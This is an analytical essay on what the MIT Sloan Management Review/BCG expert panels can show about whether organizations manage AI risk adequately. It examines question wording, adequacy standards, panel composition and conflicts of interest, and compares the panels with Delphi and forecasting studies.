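# What agree-or-disagree expert panels can tell us about whether AI risk is managed well

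## What these panels are and what they have said about AI risk

An agree-or-disagree panel is a standing group of chosen experts who each mark how far they agree with a statement, usually with a short comment. Magazines, consultancies and research groups use such panels to gauge informed opinion quickly on matters that are hard to measure directly, such as the management of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 the business magazine MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) put this statement to their panel: "Organizations are sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities to address AI-related risks." The magazine's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% of the panelists disagreed or strongly disagreed.

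A share like that measures stated adequacy, which is what people say about whether risk management is good enough, their own or others'. Revealed adequacy is what conduct, tests, audits and outcomes show. The opinions of well-placed people may be a decent guide to revealed adequacy, but that needs an argument, because the panel's procedure does not require anyone to examine an organization before answering.

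### How the panel works

MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG began studying responsible AI in the winter of 2022, according to the magazine's *Artificial Intelligence in the Enterprise*. They choose the panelists themselves and describe the panels as "curated", so the members are not a random sample of AI experts. The magazine described the 2023 panel as more than 20 industry practitioners, academics, researchers and policy makers. Practitioners here are people who work on AI or its risks inside an organization, not academics or outside critics. Many members return. Linda Leopold of the clothing retailer H&M and Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, commented in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so comparing years partly means comparing the same people's answers over time. The number of panelists behind each result also varies. The magazine counted 22 panelists in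 its research note for 2023, but three of that year's results are based on 18, 19 and 13.

The organizers then send out a statement, which they call a "provocation". In 2023 they planned one a month for five months. The statements are flat generalizations about "organizations", "companies" or "most RAI programs" (RAI stands for responsible AI), and are meant partly to get people to write something interesting. A responsible AI program is an organization's policies, staff, processes and tools for preventing harm from its AI systems. The magazine's definition of responsible AI is wider and includes "still achieving transformative business impact", which a risk manager might not count as a goal.

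Each panelist answers strongly agree, agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree, or strongly disagree. Survey researchers call a statement with ordered answers like these a Likert item, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in 1932. Likert added up the answers to many items on one subject, so that quirks in the wording of any one item would tend to have little effect on the total. The panel uses one item at a time, so quirks in its wording directly affect the result.

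Panelists also explain their answers in a few sentences, and these comments are often more informative than the answers themselves. In 2024 the dissenters mainly cited the speed of the technology, the ambiguity of the risks, and the limits of regulation. Ellen Nielsen, chief data officer at the oil company Chevron, wrote that demand for AI governance and risk experts was outpacing supply. Ya Xu, head of data and AI at LinkedIn, wrote that not every company could afford the resources and expertise that good risk management requires. Others questioned the premise, including David Hardoon, chief executive of Aboitiz Data Innovation, who held that most of the risks are not specific to AI.

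Panelists' comments do not always match the answers they chose. In the poll behind MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Responsible AI Programs Ready for Generative AI?* (2023), Leopold chose "neither agree nor disagree" on whether most programs were unprepared for generative AI, but then wrote, "I believe most responsible AI programs are unprepared." Counting that comment as agreement would raise the share agreeing from 12 of 19 (63%) to 13 of 19 (68%). Philip Dawson, head of AI policy at the firm Armilla AI, agreed with the statement in the magazine's *Responsible AI at Risk* (2023) that responsible AI programs effectively address the risks of AI tools bought or borrowed from outside. But he commented that many companies "simply do not conduct tailored assessments" of the outside tools they buy. The magazine had expected this statement to be straightforward, but noticed that some panelists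 had answered about what organizations do and others about what they ought to do.

The editors add the two "agree" answers, or the two "disagree" answers, to get a headline figure. The generative AI poll is the clearest example because the article prints the whole distribution. Four of the 19 panelists strongly agreed and eight agreed, for a total of 12, or 63%. Three chose the midpoint, three disagreed, and one strongly disagreed. Combining the answers hides how strongly panelists agreed or disagreed, and with panels this small, each person accounts for about five percentage points.

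The last step is a list of recommendations. The 2024 list had four, including that organizations should increase their investment in tools for reducing risk and act before further regulation arrives. The articles' writers base these recommendations on the panelists' comments and their own experience of responsible AI projects. One regular writer, Steven Mills, is a managing director and partner at BCG. The recommendations are therefore the advice of the magazine and BCG, not a panel result like the 62%.

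In 2024 the organizers also put the risk management statement to ChatGPT, and the magazine quoted its answer alongside the human comments. ChatGPT answered that many organizations "are bolstering risk management" and that "ongoing adaptation is vital". It did not choose a point on the scale or use the word "sufficiently", which had made the statement contentious. The answer is very weak evidence about organizations, because a language model's reply to such a prompt mostly restates what people have already written, and this one contains no facts about any organization.

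The best-known model for the format is the panel of academic economists that the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business has run since the early 2010s. Like the AI panel, it publishes a statement, a distribution of answers and short comments. But the economists can answer "uncertain" or "no opinion", while the AI panel's only neutral option is "neither agree nor disagree", which could mean doubt, a mixed picture or a dislike of the question. The economists also rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the school shows the results with and without weighting by confidence. The AI panel's percentages give equal weight to a specialist who is sure and a generalist who is guessing.

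### What the panel has said

Some statements in the series are about how things are, and others are about what should be done. Agreement with the second kind is evidence of the panelists' principles, but not of how well AI risk is managed. The first question was about what should be done. Kiron, Renieris and Mills (2022), in *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI*, reported that 18 of 21 panelists thought responsible AI should be on top management's agenda.

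The table collects the statements about how things are. The earliest comes from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology Issue* (2022), and the 2023 statement on spending comes from its *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?*. The last two come from its *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* and *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, both from 2024.

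| Year | Statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Executives usually think of RAI as a technology issue." | 20 panelists: 8 agree or strongly agree, 9 neither, 3 disagree or strongly disagree |
| 2023 | "RAI programs effectively address the risks of using or integrating third-party AI tools." | 18 panelists: half agree or strongly agree |
| 2023 | "Most RAI programs are unprepared to address the risks of new generative AI tools." | 19 panelists: 21.1% strongly agree, 42.1% agree, 15.8% neither, 15.8% disagree, 5.3% strongly disagree |
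| 2023 | "[C]ompanies are making adequate investments in RAI" (opening clause: "As the business community becomes more aware of AI's risks") | 13 panelists: 11 "reluctant to agree" |
| 2024 | "Organizations are sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities to address AI-related risks." | 62% disagree or strongly disagree |
| 2024 | "Organizations will be ready to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act" (time limit: "as they phase in over the next 12 months") | 47% disagree or strongly disagree, 33% neither, 20% agree or strongly agree |
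| 2024 | "There is sufficient international alignment on emerging codes of conduct and standards" (purpose: "for global companies to effectively implement RAI requirements across the organization") | 72% disagree or strongly disagree |

The results are generally gloomy, but the rows do not all measure the same thing. The international alignment statement is mainly about the rules companies face and only indirectly about their conduct. The statement on the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, is a prediction. The 2022 statement is about what executives think. The other four directly assess what organizations were doing about AI risk, but panelists interpreted one of them, on third-party tools, in two different ways.

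The statements also differ in what agreement means. Survey researchers call a statement positively keyed if agreeing with it means things are good, and negatively keyed if agreeing means they are bad. The generative AI statement is negatively keyed, and the other three direct judgments are positively keyed. So "63% agree" in 2023 and "62% disagree" in 2024 are both bad news, and they look like the same result a year apart. They probably don't show a trend or the absence of one, because the subject and the wording both changed, and wording alone can shift answers.

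The reported results also depend on how the editors counted midpoint answers. For the investment statement, they reported the number who were "reluctant to agree", which included the midpoint as well as the two "disagree" answers. At least two panelists, Dawson and Triveni Gandhi of the software company Dataiku, had chosen the midpoint. Gandhi's reason was that programs vary widely and expectations are unclear. For the EU AI Act, the editors reported the 47% who disagreed and called the panel divided. If they had included the midpoint again, they would have reported that 80% were reluctant to agree. Similarly, the 62% figure, when quoted alone, doesn't show whether the other 38% were satisfied or undecided.

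Comments on the EU AI Act show another way a result can mislead. The law's obligations take effect in stages, and the panelist Idoia Salazar explained that those for most high-risk systems were due only after two years. Rainer Hoffmann, chief data officer at the German energy company EnBW, wrote that full compliance within one year seemed impossible, notably for large organizations. He may well have been right, but the statement covered only the requirements due in the next 12 months, so anyone who disagreed for this reason was judging a harder task than the one it described.

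Since 2024 the series has turned towards principles. The first statement of 2025, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable*, was that companies such as DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic "can be held accountable for how their products are developed", and 73% agreed. Many panelists took "can" to mean "can and should", although the statement sounds like a claim about how things are. Dawson, who agreed with it, also said that developers "remain largely insulated from liability in practice". The 73% therefore doesn't show that anyone is holding these companies to account.

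The second, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025), was "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems", where explainability means being able to give people a clear account of why a system made a decision. Of 30 panelists, 77% disagreed. This statement is about how two safeguards relate, and its truth doesn't depend on whether any company uses them. Later that year the panel considered whether agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with little human supervision, calls for new management approaches. The year's final statement, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do We Need Humanlike AI?*, was that responsible governance "requires questioning the necessity of overly humanlike agentic AI systems". Nearly 80% agreed. In 2026, nearly 80% agreed that responsible AI practices should address effects on the workforce, according to *Responsible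 AI and Workforce Impact* (2026), an account by Data Privacy Brasil, one panelist's organization. Both of these statements are about what should be done. So was a 2024 question about whether organizations should disclose how their products use AI, covered in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust*.

None of these later statements addresses whether organizations manage AI risk well enough. As of late 2026, the most recent answers on that question are from 2023 and 2024, and they concern organizations as they were then.

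### Other kinds of expert survey

News reports often confuse the panel with other instruments, some of them from the same publisher. The most likely confusion is with the large executive survey that MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG also run, which has far more respondents, who answer about their own employer. BCG (2022) described a survey of 1,093 executives in which only 25% had comprehensive responsible AI programs in place, and BCG (2023) described one with 1,240 respondents. All came from organizations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, which excludes the small firms where several of the 2024 panelists thought the problem was worst. In the 2023 investment article, the magazine compared the two instruments and judged that the panelists "largely affirmed" the survey, in which fewer than half of respondents thought their company was prepared to make adequate investments. But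 the survey question was how far "your organization is prepared to invest", and the panel's was whether companies in general were investing adequately. A company can be prepared to invest and still invest too little, so the two results are compatible, but neither is much of a check on the other.

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in repeated rounds and shows them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They can then correct a misread definition or change their minds without having to defer to whoever is most senior. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than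 $100 billion in losses. If organizations and governments kept their existing practices and added no new safeguards against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The average for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, five risks stayed above 10%. This is close to a judgment on whether existing practices are adequate, since experts who thought they were would be unlikely to expect new safeguards to reduce the risks so much. The figures are still opinion, and Saeri and colleagues note that they "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Unlike an answer of "disagree", though, they show how much harm the experts expect.

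Members of a forecasting panel also give probabilities, but for events whose outcomes will be known by a later date, such as whether a regulator will fine a particular company before the end of next year. Their forecasts can therefore be scored. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. After enough questions, the scores show whose probabilities deserve trust. Some forecasts take too long to settle for this to help. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. An agree-or-disagree panel builds up no record that can be scored. The EU AI Act statement came nearest to a forecast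 because it had a deadline, but nobody can say which panelists were right because it had no test for "ready".

The fourth instrument is the panel that grades named companies. Its reviewers read evidence about each company, such as published policies and test results, and grade the company against set criteria. One example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which gives letter grades to leading AI developers. These grades are still judgments, and reviewers can be harsh or lenient. But a company that thinks its grade is unfair can dispute it by producing a document, and a reader can look up the criterion. The 2024 statement named no organization, so none can contest the 62% in this way.

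## What "managed well" means in a poll statement

Before panelists can agree or disagree that "Organizations are sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities to address AI-related risks", they have to decide for themselves which organizations and risks to consider, how much is sufficient, and whether to judge the capabilities organizations have or how fast they are adding to them.

"Organizations" could mean every organization that uses AI or just the large companies that panelists tend to know. Small firms get most of the weight if each organization counts once, but big firms do if organizations are weighted by AI use. "AI-related risks" is just as broad. Yan Chow, who leads the health care business at the software company Automation Anywhere, disagreed with the statement, and his comment in MIT Sloan Management Review covers deepfakes, biased loan approvals and job displacement.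 A manager who sees risk management as protecting the company might not count job displacement.

The distinction between level and speed matters because an organization can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a company needs 60 controls and has 30. It adds 15 a year while the need grows by 5, so it will catch up in three years, but today it has only half of what it needs. Another company needs 60 controls and has 80, but adds only 2 a year while the need grows by 5. It is well protected today but will fall behind in just under seven years. In a video, BCG restated the 2024 result as 62% of experts saying that risk management processes "are not expanding fast enough". That wording is about speed, and the panelists never saw it.

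### Four answers from the same facts

In this example, four panelists agree on all the facts. 1,000 organizations use AI, and 100 large firms account for most of the use. The panelists share a checklist of 40 risks, of which 20 are technical or legal, such as data leaks, and 20 are social, such as job losses. Each large firm has controls for 16 of the technical and legal risks, up from 10 a year ago. Each small firm has controls for 5, up from 2. No firm has controls for any of the social risks. AI use grew by 25% over the same year.

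| Panelist | Organizations | Risks | Standard | What the panelist sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large firms | Technical and legal | Controls for 75% of risks | 80% | Agree |
| B | Every firm counted once | Technical and legal | Controls for 75% of risks | 25% at 900 of 1,000 firms | Strongly disagree |
| C | Large firms | All 40 | Controls for 75% of risks | 40% | Disagree |
| D | Every firm counted once | Technical and legal | Controls growing faster than AI use | Growth of 60% at large firms and 150% at small ones | Strongly agree |

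The editors would report that the panel was evenly divided, although its members don't disagree about any facts. Showing one another their evidence wouldn't change anyone's answer. Replacing D with someone who reads the statement as B does would raise the share disagreeing from 50% to 75%, even if no organization changed. The standard matters as much as the other choices. If A wanted controls for all 20 technical and legal risks, A would disagree too.

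### What the panelists' comments show

Some real panelists came close to this. Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, agreed with the 2024 statement. He wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review that companies probably already apply extensive risk management practices and "they're just not called AI risk management". David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation disagreed with the statement, although he thought most of the risks were not specific to AI and that organizations were fitting AI into their existing risk frameworks.

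Hardoon's other reason, in his comment for MIT Sloan Management Review, was that few organizations had put AI into everyday operation, so they had limited need to expand risk management. Taken alone, that is a reason to think a small expansion would be enough. He seems to have answered whether organizations were expanding risk management, rather than whether they were expanding it enough. People who see the 62% figure would probably take his answer as a sign of alarm, but he doesn't sound especially alarmed in his comment.

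Simone Oldekop and Idoia Salazar, who both commented in MIT Sloan Management Review, make a similar pair. Oldekop, head of responsible AI at the optics manufacturer Carl Zeiss, chose "neither agree nor disagree" and said that progress depended on the sector and was often greater in heavily regulated ones such as finance. Salazar, president of the Spanish AI ethics observatory OdiseIA, also thought that regulated sectors had made a start, but she disagreed with the statement because "most organizations are still in the early stages". Short comments don't list everything a person believes, so the people in these pairs may also disagree about some facts. But their reasons are close enough that much of the difference in their answers probably comes from how they read the statement.

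Katia Walsh, chief digital officer at Harvard Business School, wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review that she disagreed because AI moves too fast for anyone to do anything "sufficiently". If she meant this literally, she would have disagreed however well organizations managed the risks, so her answer is no evidence of how well they do. She may have been exaggerating to say that organizations are behind. When the panel considered the EU AI Act, which lists requirements, she distinguished between them. She chose the midpoint and wrote that some organizations would have to meet the cybersecurity requirements immediately, while the transparency requirement might be unattainable.

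Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a research scientist at Intel Labs, used a standard almost as hard to meet. In 2023 she disagreed that companies were making adequate investments in responsible AI, partly because "there is always room for improvement", according to MIT Sloan Management Review. That is true of nearly everything, so her standard makes "adequate" mean nearly "perfect". In 2024 she chose the midpoint on risk management because the question was so broad.

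When Hardoon answered the 2023 investment statement, he quoted a dictionary definition of "adequate", "sufficient for a specific need or requirement", and thought that investments in regulated industries might meet it. He objected that in other industries companies do not face the same standards, nobody has agreed on what is "sufficient" or "acceptable", and there is no mechanism to verify third parties. This is a good objection to the statement, but it is not clear why it should lead to "disagree". Without a standard, it is as hard to call investments inadequate as adequate. Triveni Gandhi, who had a similar complaint, chose the midpoint.

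Even one person's opinion is hard to follow from the answers alone. Linda Leopold of H&M gave a more negative answer in 2024 than in 2023, but her comments were already pessimistic in 2023. That year she wrote that most programs were unprepared for generative AI, yet chose the midpoint. Her full comment for MIT Sloan Management Review added that a company with a strong program "should be somewhat prepared", so she may have been averaging the two groups, although the statement was only about "most" programs. Later that year she also chose the midpoint on investment, while writing that most companies would probably need to invest more. In 2024 she disagreed with the risk management statement. She thought many organizations were expanding their capabilities, but added, "But is it sufficient? And does it happen fast enough? Probably not."

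Sanjay Sarma, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, was unusual in naming a test that someone could carry out. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, he strongly disagreed because he did not see companies placing AI on a risk and audit "heat map", a chart that plots each risk by likelihood and impact. An outsider with access to a company's risk documents could check whether he was right about that company. But a heat map shows only that a company has assessed its risks, and a company could assess them well and then do nothing about them.

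### Standards the panel could have used

There are several established ways to decide whether risk management is good enough, and they can give different results for the same company. Take an imaginary retailer whose chatbot answers questions about refunds. Its wrong answers cost people $1 million a year. The retailer could take four measures, in this order:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly harm avoided | Yearly harm remaining |
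|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review disputed answers | $50,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Tests before each update | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Live monitoring | $150,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| A second system checks every answer | $300,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

**Legal compliance** means that the retailer obeys the laws that apply to it. These include laws written for AI and, as Drees & Sommer's *Responsible AI in Practice* notes, general laws on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination. The EU AI Act requires a risk management system for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. A refund chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so the retailer could comply with the Act without taking any of the four measures. Rainer Hoffmann of EnBW disagreed with the 2024 statement partly because the Act focuses on high-risk applications. He wrote in MIT Sloan Management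 Review that this left him skeptical that companies would address the risks of all the others. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to judge that the remaining risk is "acceptable", which raises much the same problem the panelists had with "sufficient".

**Conformity with a risk management standard** is mostly about process. The Society of Actuaries' *AI Risk Management Frameworks* explains that the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and meant to help organizations identify, assess and reduce AI risks. The NIST framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The retailer would assign responsibility for the chatbot, document its uses and risks, measure its errors, and decide what to do about them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, requires risk assessments,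 plans for treating the risks, internal audits and regular management reviews. Outside auditors can certify that an organization conforms to it. Both documents let the organization decide how much risk to accept, so the retailer could conform whether it had one of the four measures in place or all of them.

**Residual risk within a declared tolerance** is a more definite standard. Residual risk is what remains after an organization has applied its controls. The retailer would have to state in advance how much risk it will accept, estimate how much remains, and compare the two. If its tolerance is $650,000 a year, the first measure is enough, but at $300,000 it needs three. A weakness of this standard is that the retailer sets its own tolerance. At an event that Axios (2025) covered, Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology described large risk appetites as one of the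 biggest challenges in managing AI risk. Outsiders also can't apply this standard unless the company publishes its tolerance and its residual risk. Ryan Carrier, founder of the nonprofit ForHumanity, complained in MIT Sloan Management Review's 2024 article of a "failure to disclose residual risk".

**Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable** is a standard from British safety law. An organization must keep adding measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law does not fix a ratio, but suppose the retailer treats three to one as grossly disproportionate. It must then adopt live monitoring, which costs 1.5 times the harm it avoids, but can leave out the second system, which costs six times the harm it avoids.

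**Marginal benefit equal to marginal cost** is the economist's standard. The retailer spends until one more dollar would avoid exactly one dollar of harm. Measures usually can't be bought a dollar at a time, so in practice it stops when the next one would cost more than it saves, which here is after two measures. The result depends on whose losses count. If the retailer bears only a fifth of the harm and ignores the rest, testing before each update saves it $50,000 and costs $100,000, so it stops after one measure.

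A retailer that had taken the first two measures could therefore comply with the AI Act, conform to both process standards, stay within a tolerance of $650,000 and satisfy an economist, and still fall short of what is reasonably practicable. Two experts who knew everything about it could honestly disagree about whether its risk management was sufficient. Panelists also had standards in mind other than these five. Stefaan Verhulst, a cofounder of the Governance Laboratory at New York University, disagreed with the poll statement because organizations mostly neglect to secure what he called in MIT Sloan Management Review a "social license", which means that their uses of AI should match society's values and expectations.

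### Whether the statement measures adequacy

Psychologists call what a question is supposed to measure a construct. A question has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Validity matters most for things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or the adequacy of risk management. One test is whether answers change when the construct changes. If companies managed AI risk much better, more panelists should agree with the 2024 statement. Another test is whether answers depend on anything other than the construct. Walsh's answer depended on the pace of technology, and Hardoon's 2023 answer depended on the lack of an agreed standard. A company could greatly improve its risk management without changing either of those.

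A narrower statement would have better construct validity, for example "Most EU banks that use AI to decide on loans have tested it for discrimination in the past year." This specifies the organizations, the risk and the standard, and it concerns what banks have done so far, not how fast they are improving. Someone could also check whether it is true. But it covers only a small part of AI risk management, and covering the rest would take dozens of such statements.

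Surveys of organizations can ask narrower questions than the panel's. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) used a model of responsible AI maturity to survey 1,000 organizations about which measures they had adopted. Readers can disagree with the model, but they know what the results refer to. In its *2025 global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025), White & Case asked whether the respondent's own organization had controls to monitor AI and ensure that it was trustworthy and reliable. Of 159 respondents, 79% answered yes, 8% no, and 13% did not know. This looks far more positive than the panel's 62%, but the law firm asked only people who had already said that their organization considered the risks of new technologies such as AI in its risk management. Both results could also be true, because a company can have controls that are not sufficient.

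### What organizations should do and what they do

Riyanka Roy Choudhury, a fellow at Stanford's CodeX center, seems to have been one of the panelists who answered the 2023 statement on third-party tools as if it were about what ought to happen. She strongly agreed that responsible AI programs "effectively address" the risks, but her comment in MIT Sloan Management Review was mostly about the programs' purpose, including their "primary responsibility" to see that companies deploy these tools responsibly. In 2024 she strongly disagreed that organizations were sufficiently expanding their risk management. She need not have changed her mind, because her earlier comment was mainly about what programs are supposed to do and the later one was about how well organizations were doing.

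*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest example of a survey about what ought to happen. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, academia and civil society, 51 responded in April and May 2023. The survey had 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. All but one respondent (98%) agreed with each of seven practices, including assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, and commissioning outside audits of models.

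None of this is evidence that the companies did these things. An expert can agree that "labs should commission outside audits" whether every lab does so or none does. Schuett and colleagues thought it unlikely that the labs followed every practice "to a sufficient degree". They found that OpenAI had announced plans to commission outside audits of its models, but found no similar statements from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Respondents also tended to agree that labs should have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team, but judging by public information, the labs seemed to have none of these. Yet respondents who worked at AGI labs agreed with the 50 statements more strongly on average than those from academia or civil society.

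Vague wording probably helped to produce the agreement, as Schuett and colleagues suspected. One statement was that labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage, and it is hard to imagine an expert disagreeing with that. The survey also did not specify when labs should adopt the practices, so some respondents may have been thinking of that year and others of a time when AGI was close. By contrast, 25.5% chose "I don't know" in response to a statement that labs should adopt a framework for managing risk across the whole organization, such as NIST's. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents did not know the frameworks. If so, members of other panels may not have a particular framework in mind when they judge what is "sufficient".

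### The case for vague statements

A defender of the 2024 statement could reply that it doesn't need to be precise to reveal that well-informed people are worried. MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG made a similar argument about investment in 2023. They conceded that there were no industry standards and that rational executives could differ about what was adequate, but held that "epistemic questions should not be a barrier to action". This is often right for a manager. The retailer can see that it should spend $50,000 on staff review to avoid $400,000 of harm without first defining how much risk management is enough.

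Agreement among panelists who use different standards also has some value. If organizations fall short on legal compliance, on process and on residual risk, they are probably managing AI risk badly whichever standard is best. But the agreement is only informative if organizations could have met the standards the panelists used, and nobody could meet Walsh's if it is read literally. Readers also need to know which standard each panelist applied, and many of the comments don't make that clear.

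Anyone who defends the statement this way concedes that the panelists share only their concern. That concern may be worth knowing about, especially if they have good reasons for it, but it doesn't show which organizations are falling short, by how much, or whether more spending would help. A defender can therefore report that 62% of the panel was dissatisfied, but can't present that figure as a measurement of how well organizations manage AI risk.

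## Who is on the panel and what they are placed to know

A person can know a lot about AI, risk management, or what many organizations actually do without knowing much about the other two. A computer scientist may understand why language models produce false information without ever having seen a company's risk register, which lists its risks and who is responsible for each. A bank's risk officer may be very good at setting limits and checking that staff keep to them, but know mostly how that bank does it.

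Knowledge of AI and risk management helps a panelist decide what would count as "sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities". To judge whether organizations meet that standard, the panelist also needs to know what a fair number of them do, and can only guess otherwise.

### People who see inside many organizations

A few jobs provide this kind of knowledge. The last column of the table covers the 29 people known to have answered the 2024 statement on risk management. It is based on their published job titles and employers.

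| Group | What they see | What they tend to miss | On the 2024 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Policies, test records and logs | Organizations that avoid audits | Two people from audit and testing bodies |
| Insurers | Applications for cover, and claims | Uninsured organizations and small losses | Nobody |
| Regulators | Documents they can force companies to hand over | Companies outside their remit or that nobody complains about | Nobody |
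| Consultants | Clients' programs, often in several industries | Organizations that don't want advice or can't afford it | Nobody |
| Incident responders | What failed and why | Organizations where nothing failed or nobody noticed | Nobody |

None of these groups sees a representative set of organizations. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 companies manage AI risk well and 500 manage it badly, and that a consultancy advises 10% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It has 50 well-managed clients and 150 badly managed ones. Its consultants could judge every client correctly and still conclude that 75% of companies manage AI risk badly, when the true figure is 50%. Auditors whose clients all volunteered might make the opposite mistake, since companies with something to hide tend not to volunteer. But someone who has examined 200 companies has much more evidence to start from, when correcting for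 bias, than someone who has worked at two.

### The members

MIT Sloan Management Review's 2024 article on risk management quotes 26 panelists. Simone Oldekop of Carl Zeiss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins of Intel Labs and Stefaan Verhulst of the Governance Laboratory also answered, so at least 29 people took part. Fourteen of them worked for companies, six for universities and seven for nonprofits. The other two were Tshilidzi Marwala, a United Nations undersecretary general, and the researcher Nanjira Sambuli.

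The companies vary widely and include the farmers' cooperative Land O'Lakes, the Singaporean bank DBS and Cold Chain Technologies, which makes packaging for goods that have to stay cold. The jobs vary less. Most of the company members led work on data, technology or AI, or ran the whole business, and none of the 29 had "risk", "audit" or "insurance" in their title. The panel therefore looks stronger on AI than on risk management, although members may have experience that their titles don't show. Ryan Carrier, for example, spent 25 years in finance and ran a hedge fund before he founded ForHumanity, which promotes independent audits of AI systems, according to his profile in MIT Sloan Management Review.

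Two members, Carrier and Franziska Weindauer, come from audit and testing bodies. Weindauer heads TÜV AI.Lab, a company that Germany's TÜV testing and certification firms set up to work on tests for AI.

Nearly half of the 29 worked in the United States and more than a quarter in Europe. The rest were mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, but none worked for a Chinese organization. Aisha Naseer, of the British arm of the Chinese company Huawei, had been a member in 2022 and 2023. The executive survey that MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG ran in 2023 covered China much better, with 201 responses from there, according to the magazine.

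The panel has also grown. Kiron and colleagues described 22 experts in 2022, 21 of whom answered the first question, while BCG put the number that year at more than 25. In 2024, at least 37 people responded to one or both of the first two statements, including those whom MIT Sloan Management Review quotes only on the EU AI Act.

Much of the membership changed between 2023 and 2024. Of 20 people known to have answered in 2023, only eight are among the 29. A few of the others may have answered without being quoted, and Triveni Gandhi of Dataiku returned for the statement on the EU AI Act. But officers from Salesforce, eBay and the Mayo Clinic, whom the magazine quoted in 2023, do not appear in either 2024 article. So the 63% who thought most programs unprepared for generative AI in 2023 were largely different people from the 62% who were dissatisfied with risk management in 2024. The membership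 changed less the next year, and at least 20 of the 29 commented again in 2025.

Six people commented in all four years from 2022 to 2025, but not all of them held the same job throughout. Richard Benjamins was chief AI and data strategist at the telecommunications company Telefónica in 2022 and 2023. He represented the observatory OdiseIA in 2024 and his own company, RAIght.ai, in 2025. Some organizations also stayed on the panel but changed their representatives. Ashley Casovan represented the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, in 2022 and 2023, followed by Var Shankar in 2024 and Jeff Easley in 2025.

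### How people come to be members

Nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 62% as an estimate of what experts in general think, because there is no register of people who understand AI risk management. Such a register would serve as a sampling frame, a list from which researchers draw members at random, as they could from a register of licensed accountants. Random selection lets them calculate how far the sample's answers are likely to be from those of everyone on the list.

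The organizers probably favor people who are already prominent. In 2023 they called the members "RAI thought leaders", as MIT Sloan Management Review reports. They are unlikely to notice someone who has spent ten years examining companies' systems but never given a talk about it. The organizers also draw on the same people more than once. They interviewed four people for the report on their 2022 executive survey. Three were panelists (Linda Leopold of H&M, Katia Walsh and Brian Yutko), and the fourth, Kathy Baxter, worked at Salesforce with the panelist Paula Goldman.

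Members then have to be willing to publish their opinions with their names and employers attached. This is a particular problem for an adequacy statement, because the people who know most about other organizations often have a duty to keep quiet. An auditor can't describe a client's failings in a magazine, and a regulator may not want to prejudge a case. Academics and campaigners have fewer constraints of this kind.

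Some members also skip questions. In 2023, nine of the 22 members did not respond to the statement on investment. Of the 13 who did, 11 (85%) were reluctant to agree with it. If the other nine had all agreed, those 11 would have been only 50% of the panel. There is no particular reason to think all nine would have agreed, but members with a complaint may be more likely to respond.

### What the organizers and members stand to gain

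BCG sells advice on responsible AI. Steven Mills, who helps write the panel articles' recommendations, is BCG's chief AI ethics officer and guides clients as they design and carry out their own programs, according to the biographies in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022). The panel's findings give BCG a reason to offer companies help only if they show that companies are doing too little.

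BCG has used its survey with the magazine in this way. In an interview on the firm's website, one of its leaders noted that fewer than 20% of respondents had a fully implemented responsible AI program. A colleague guessed that even these programs covered only the AI that the companies knew about, and the two then explained what a successful program requires. The guess had some basis, since a client's head of enterprise risk had told the firm that he was comfortable with the company's official AI projects but worried about the AI he didn't know about. Consultants hear things like this because companies pay them for advice, so it is hard to get their evidence free of their commercial interest.

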